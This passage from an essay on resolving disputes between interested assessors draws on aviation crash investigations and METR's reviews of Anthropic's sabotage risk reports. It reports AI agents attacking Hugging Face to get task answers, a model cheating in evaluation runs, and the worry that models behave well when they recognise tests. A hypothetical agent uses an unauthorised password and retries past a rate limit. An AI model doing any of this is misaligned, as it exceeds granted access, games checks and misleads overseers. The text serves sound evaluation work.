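If only one person represents each side, a difference between them could come from their personal habits or their stakes. It is better to have several people on each side code the records separately. If all three staff members flag fewer records than any of three outsiders, luck could still explain it, since chance alone would separate two groups of three this completely one time in ten. With six people on each side, that would happen about one time in 460.

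### Other false alarms

The developer's staff may flag fewer records because they recognise routine errors. That expertise should give them a higher d-prime, which they don't have in the example. But the seeded records can reveal such expertise only if they include oddities that insiders, unlike outsiders, recognise as harmless.

A lack of skill can also change an assessor's threshold for flagging a record. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, estimated that differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' pneumonia diagnoses. Less skilled radiologists used a lower threshold for diagnosing pneumonia, which makes sense if missing a case is worse than a false alarm. An outsider who is new to a company's logs may likewise flag more records out of uncertainty, without wanting any particular answer.

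The outsiders may also be unusually severe. If the organiser chose well-known critics of AI companies, the gap reflects their severity as much as the staff's leniency. The organiser can avoid this by drawing the outsiders by lottery from a qualified pool. An organiser who has already chosen them can add a third group with no tie to either side and see whether its judgments are closer to the staff's or the outsiders'.

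Seeded records that are too easy can hide a real difference. Robson and colleagues point out that untrained people have correctly answered many of the cases in some fingerprint proficiency tests. Suppose the seeded incidents are so blatant that each group flags 39 of the 40 serious records and one of the 40 harmless ones. The groups would appear to use the same threshold, even though they disagree about the real records. Their corrected counts would be about 28 for the developer and 56 for the outsiders. Both groups read the same records, so these counts should be similar, and a gap that wide suggests that the seeded records don't resemble the real ones.

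Small samples can mislead in either direction. If two groups disagree on only five records and the developer is milder on all five, the exact version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.06, so five disagreements are too few to reach the usual cut-off even when they all go the same way. Averaging over many scenarios, Fagerland and colleagues found that about 100 records were enough to detect a gap of 15 percentage points four times out of five, and about 40 for a gap of 25 points. They warn against using these averages to plan a study, because the number needed varies a lot from case to case.

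### When only one interested assessor has seen the data

Often only the developer has read the records. If its error rates are known from seeded records, its conclusions are still useful, but a finding that a record is serious deserves more weight than a finding that it is harmless. In the example, the staff flag 60% of serious records and 5% of harmless ones. If a reader initially thinks a record is equally likely to be serious or harmless, the developer calling it serious raises the chance that it is serious from 50% to 92%, while calling it harmless lowers that chance only to 30%.

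The same calculation for the outsiders gives 85% and 15%. A finding that goes against the assessor's usual leaning is therefore more informative and deserves more weight than one that fits it, whether it is a lenient developer's admission of a problem or a severe critic's reassurance.

Usually nobody has measured the error rates, but a reader can try a plausible range and see whether the decision changes. If the developer's specificity is 95% and its sensitivity is between 50% and 80%, its 32 flagged records imply a true total between 29 and 49. If the release stops at a total of 50, it would go ahead, but only narrowly at the top of that range. If the sensitivity were 45%, the total would be 55 and the release would stop, so a careful reader would not rely on the developer's count here.

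Another approach is to work out how many mistakes would overturn the conclusion. The developer called 168 records harmless and 32 serious. If all 32 are correct, 18 errors among the 168, or about one in nine, would bring the serious total to 50. An outsider could re-read a random sample of the 168, much as independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' readings in Gujarat. If the outsider reads 30 and finds none that are serious, the true share of serious records among the 168 is probably below 10%, just under the one in nine needed. If the developer refuses to allow this, anyone who has to make a decision should plan for the high end of the range.

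None of these adjustments can make up for incidents that the developer left out when it chose the 200 records.

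## Settling disagreements and writing the conclusion

Even when two assessors know that they disagree and which of them is more lenient, they still have to write a conclusion that other people can act on. Splitting the difference is usually wrong. If a developer counts 30 serious incidents and an outside evaluator counts 60, either may be right, but nobody has a reason to believe there were 45.

It is more useful to find the decision at which the two readings part. Anyone with both sides' working files can take the evaluator's count and apply the developer's decisions to it one at a time. Suppose the 60 falls to 56 when the evaluator looks only at the records the developer examined, and to 53 under the developer's coding. Leaving out the incidents that the developer blamed on a faulty test setup brings it down to 33, and merging repeats brings it to 30. One decision accounts for 20 of the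 30 missing incidents, so the two sides should start with the setup faults. (The figures depend a little on the order of the steps, so it is worth repeating the exercise in reverse.)

Each side then writes down what evidence would change its mind. Here they could repair the faults and rerun each of the 20 tests several times, because a model may act differently from one run to the next. If the agents mostly behave well once the setup works, the developer had good reason to blame the setup, but if they mostly misbehave again, the evaluator had good reason to count the tests. Both sides should pre-register their predictions.

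An experiment won't settle every disagreement. If a log is missing, the assessors should record the case as undecided until they have it. If they disagree about a definition, they can report the count under both definitions. If they disagree about how much risk is tolerable, more reading won't help, so whoever decides on the release should see both answers.

### Adversarial collaboration

In psychology, an adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents design and publish together, often with a neutral arbiter. One such study addressed conflicting findings about money and happiness. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising well beyond that income.

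Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published their answer in 2023. They went back to Killingsworth's data, in which more than 33,000 working adults had rated how they felt at random moments of the day. They suspected that the levelling-off occurred only among unhappy people. To check, they compared the least happy people at each income, then each happier group in turn, instead of comparing averages.

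Among roughly the least happy fifth of people, happiness rose with income until about $100,000 and then flattened. For everyone else it kept rising, and among the happiest it rose faster at high incomes. Both men had to give up part of their earlier view. Kahneman had overstated the plateau because the 2010 survey's yes-or-no questions could not separate fairly happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had missed the plateau because he looked at averages.

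Such collaborations don't always end in agreement. In an earlier one, from 2001, Kahneman and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig ran experiments together and still interpreted the results differently. The happiness study was also easy to settle because each side turned out to be right about some of the people. A developer and a critic arguing over whether a model is safe to release may have no such compromise, and the developer has more to lose than a researcher defending a well-known finding.

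The method would still suit some AI disputes. OpenAI wrote that its agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The two teams could rerun the test in a sealed copy of the environment, give one group of agents the answers, and truthfully tell another group that the scorer checks only the answer. If the agents with the answers still try to attack and the others stop, the outsiders' explanation is probably right. The opposite result would favour OpenAI's explanation.

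### The last minutes of EgyptAir 990

Air accident investigators can't rerun a crash to settle a disagreement, so they sometimes have to publish while they still disagree. On 31 October 1999 a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt had the right to lead the investigation, because the plane was Egyptian and fell in international waters, but it asked the American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to take over. An Egyptian team took part throughout.

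Both sides had the same flight recorder data. According to the NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002), the captain went to the toilet and left the relief first officer at the controls. The relief first officer said quietly, "I rely on God." About a minute later the autopilot disconnected, the throttles moved to idle, and the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt a plane up or down, pushed the nose down. The captain came back and asked what was happening. The elevators began to lift the nose, then moved in opposite directions. Somebody cut off the fuel to the engines, and the captain repeatedly said, "Pull with me."

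The NTSB concluded that the relief first officer's control inputs caused the crash, but it did not determine why he made them. He had calmly said his phrase 11 times, without calling for help or answering the captain. The nose came up only after the captain returned, and tests showed that the pilots could have recovered the plane. The NTSB took the split elevators to mean that one pilot was pushing on the controls while the other pulled.

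The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority thought a mechanical failure in the right elevator was a plausible cause. It pointed to sheared or deformed rivets in the elevator system, which investigators had also found on other 767s, and to the lack of evidence of a motive. It also argued that shock waves might have caused the split, because the plane had reached 99% of the speed of sound and Boeing had no validated data above 91%. The Egyptians asked for wind tunnel tests at those speeds but did not get them. They had 18 possible failures in mind, but Learmount reports in *Pilot suicide or mechanical failure?* that the NTSB ran only four in the simulator.

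Each country's conclusion suited its own side. A mechanical fault would have cleared EgyptAir, whose staff advised the Egyptian team, while a deliberate act by a pilot would have cleared Boeing and the US aviation regulator, which both took part in the investigation under the NTSB's party system.

The NTSB's reading fits the recordings better. The split came almost half a minute after the dive began, so wind tunnel tests could not have explained the start of the dive. The captain's order to "shut the engines" can't explain why the fuel levers, which a person has to pull up before moving, went to the cut-off position, because they moved about six seconds before he spoke. But the Egyptians had grounds to complain about how the NTSB reached its view. They say that officials relied on a mistranslation to encourage talk of suicide within two days of recovering the recorders. Investigators had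 first understood the Arabic phrase as "I place my fate in the hands of God", but Egyptians often say it before an ordinary task. After the early talk of suicide, the NTSB had a public position to defend.

The Egyptians' objections also had some practical value. They say that their insistence led to metallurgical tests of the rivets, and that their recommendations led the American regulator to issue two safety orders for the 767.

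The transcript shows how to record a smaller disagreement. Eleven seconds after the captain left, someone spoke three syllables. Of the ten people who prepared the transcript, four heard something like "control it", one heard something like "hydraulic", and five couldn't make it out. The four who heard "control it" all spoke Arabic, but every Arabic speaker agreed the words were not recognisably Arabic. The NTSB printed all three versions, so readers can see how weak any argument based on those syllables would be.

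The NTSB also published criticism of itself, which few organisations would choose to do. It attached the Egyptian response to its report, and that response accuses the NTSB of using "selected facts and speculative conclusions to support a predetermined theory".

### Appended comments and Ethiopian Airlines 302

The NTSB was following an international rule, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. IATA and IFALPA, the airlines' and pilots' associations, summarise the current version in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). The investigating country sends its draft to the other countries involved, such as those where the airline is based or the manufacturer built the plane. They have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. The investigating country should include the comments or append any it doesn't accept. According to guidance from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency,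 appended comments usually concern specific technical points on which the countries could not agree.

The rule worked less well after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. False readings from one sensor had led MCAS, the plane's automatic trim software, to push the nose down repeatedly. Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022 and named MCAS as the probable cause. They blamed its reliance on a single sensor and thought Boeing had told pilots too little about the software.

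American and French investigators agreed that MCAS had played a central part, but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew. The pilots had left the engines at high power, and the plane was flying so fast that they could hardly turn the manual trim wheel. The NTSB argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered. It also thought a bird had probably broken the sensor, while the Ethiopians suspected an electrical fault.

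Ethiopia owns the airline and had a reason to protect its pilots' reputation. The United States had a reason to protect Boeing and the regulator that had approved the plane. France's interests were mixed, because a French company makes half of each 737 MAX engine, but Boeing's main rival, Airbus, is based in France and gains when Boeing is blamed. The French criticism of the crew therefore deserves somewhat more weight than the American. That criticism doesn't make the Ethiopians wrong about MCAS, because without MCAS the crew would have had no dive to recover from. The countries mostly disagreed about how much space to give the crew's actions as a second cause.

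Ethiopia linked to an older version of the American comments instead of appending the final one, so the NTSB published the final version itself. The French agency also published its own comments. A right to have comments appended is much less useful to a dissenter who can't publish separately, which is often the case for AI evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements.

### Accepting a conclusion but not all of its support

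No rule like Annex 13 covers AI, but some evaluators publish partial disagreements voluntarily. In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepts Anthropic's overall conclusion but grades the claims behind it separately.

| Anthropic's claim, shortened | METR's view | METR on the reasoning |
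|---|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe is very low but not negligible | Agree | Significant issues |
| The training is unlikely to have produced dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Significant issues |
| Tests found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Sufficient |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | Significant issues |
| Limited abilities make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree | Significant issues |

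METR's main worry about the tests was that a model might behave well because it recognised them. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. In METR's own tests, Opus 4.6 had cheated in 19 runs and the previous model in five, although METR had not checked the two models in quite the same way.

METR also thought that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace a junior researcher. Three initially thought this likely and two thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after someone followed up with them, leaving none who believed it. They may have misread the question, but METR pointed out that the follow-up could have put pressure on them. If Anthropic had also questioned the other 11, who had said no,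 readers could have told whether the follow-up pushed people in one direction.

METR also said that its confidence in the conclusion came partly from the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence against obvious dangers, but weaker evidence against sabotage, which a model would presumably try to hide. Because METR gave this reason, readers who find it unconvincing know to be less confident in the conclusion.

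METR graded each issue separately, so it could have missed issues that are harmless alone but matter together. It called an issue "critical" only if it was likely to affect the main conclusion, and found none. An evaluator that needs access also has a reason to agree with the overall conclusion and criticise only the details. The separate grades make this easier to check, since another expert could accept all of METR's criticisms and still reach a harsher conclusion.

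Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommends the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which criticisms Anthropic answered. METR also marked the issues it had withdrawn or downgraded because of private information from Anthropic, so readers know where they are relying on METR's word.

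### What a company can remove

Companies have had different rights over the assessments of their models. METR (2026) let Anthropic edit its September summary of tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, and later did the same for Mythos 5.2. Other agreements gave the company a veto or a right to redact.

| Assessment in 2026 | The company's rights | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March | Redact or veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less |
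| Hugging Face investigation, August | Redact non-public information and comment on the rest | The investigators paraphrased some agents' reasoning and edited emphasis and tone |
| Misalignment review, October | Redact or veto | METR made minor wording changes and improved part of its method |
| Research acceleration, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

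METR begins such reports by telling readers whether they are missing anything important. For the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they had noted. They worked out with OpenAI how to describe the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a similar statement covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

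A statement like this is useful, but it covers only missing information, so it remains true if an evaluator moves a worrying finding to an appendix after a company objects. To address this, the evaluator could give a third party the draft it sent to the company. The third party would compare it with the published version and report how many changes made it milder and how many made it harsher. Having more milder changes wouldn't prove undue influence, since companies mostly point out the errors that hurt them, but readers would know to look at the changes.

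In November, METR could share its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. An assessor's stake can most affect the reading of ambiguous evidence like this, and readers most need a second opinion on it.

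A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, writing that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

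### The case for publishing the evidence

Cotra argues for sharing more of the evidence, which she calls "evidence transparency". Outsiders will always have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but she thinks they should be able to read the evidence on hard scientific questions and form their own view instead of trusting the evaluators' judgement.

She gives three reasons. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could join the debate about standards. And readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

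Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything, and notes that she and her colleagues did not release the prompts and code behind the Hugging Face report. One of Anthropic's two reasons for secrecy, the risk of helping attackers, is persuasive for an unrepaired security flaw but gets weaker once the company has fixed it.

The commercial reason, which covers details such as computing power and training, is harder to assess. Anthropic wants AI development to slow down, so it can argue that helping its competitors would be dangerous as well as expensive. That may be true, but a company that cared only about profit would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive applies without seeing what Anthropic removed. Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards, where helping a competitor is the aim, and weaker for a training method that would make every developer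 faster.

If a company has a good reason not to publish, a second assessor should read the evidence in confidence and say publicly whether the conclusions follow from it. Byrne's request would achieve part of this, although members of Parliament would probably need expert help to interpret the data. The UK AI Security Institute could provide that help. The institute works with Anthropic and so has a relationship to protect, but it doesn't share METR's stake in defending METR's report. Commercial secrets become less valuable with time, so a company could agree to release the redacted material after, say, a year.

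### An order for the written report

A report is easier to dispute fairly if it separates observations from opinions. The table shows one possible order for a report on the agent that found an administrator's password while repairing a program. The three assessors who read the log, one of them from the developer, are hypothetical.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts | The agent logged in with a password nobody had given it and copied 200 files. A rate limit blocked it, and it tried twice more. |
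| Coding | Serious, under the rule on access that nobody granted. All three assessors agree. |
| Inferences | Two assessors think the agent would have gone on copying without the limit, because it tried again. |
| Judgement | The developer should not give this agent wider access yet. |
| Dissent | The developer's assessor blames the exposed password and thinks removing it is enough. |
| Interests | The dissenter helped to train the agent. The other two hope the developer will invite them back. |
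| Redactions | The developer removed the server's name. No conclusion depends on it. |
| What would change the conclusion | The agent finds a password in 20 new runs and asks permission before using it in at least 19. |

Readers can go down the list until they reach an item they reject. Someone who accepts the facts and the coding but doubts the inference knows which log entries to recheck, and can ignore the argument about access until they have done so.

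The dissenters should write their own part, and the majority should edit it only to correct facts. The report should disclose the assessors' interests late, so that readers can form a view of the evidence first. It should mark each redaction where the material is missing and also list it near the end. Many people will read only the summary, so it should include the dissent and any important redactions next to the judgement.

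In the last part of the conclusion, the assessors should name an obtainable result that would change their view, who will run the test, and by what date. This part is the easiest to write vaguely, and a sentence like "We will reconsider if new evidence emerges" doesn't commit anyone to anything. If the dissenter agrees to the same test, the next report may not need a dissent.
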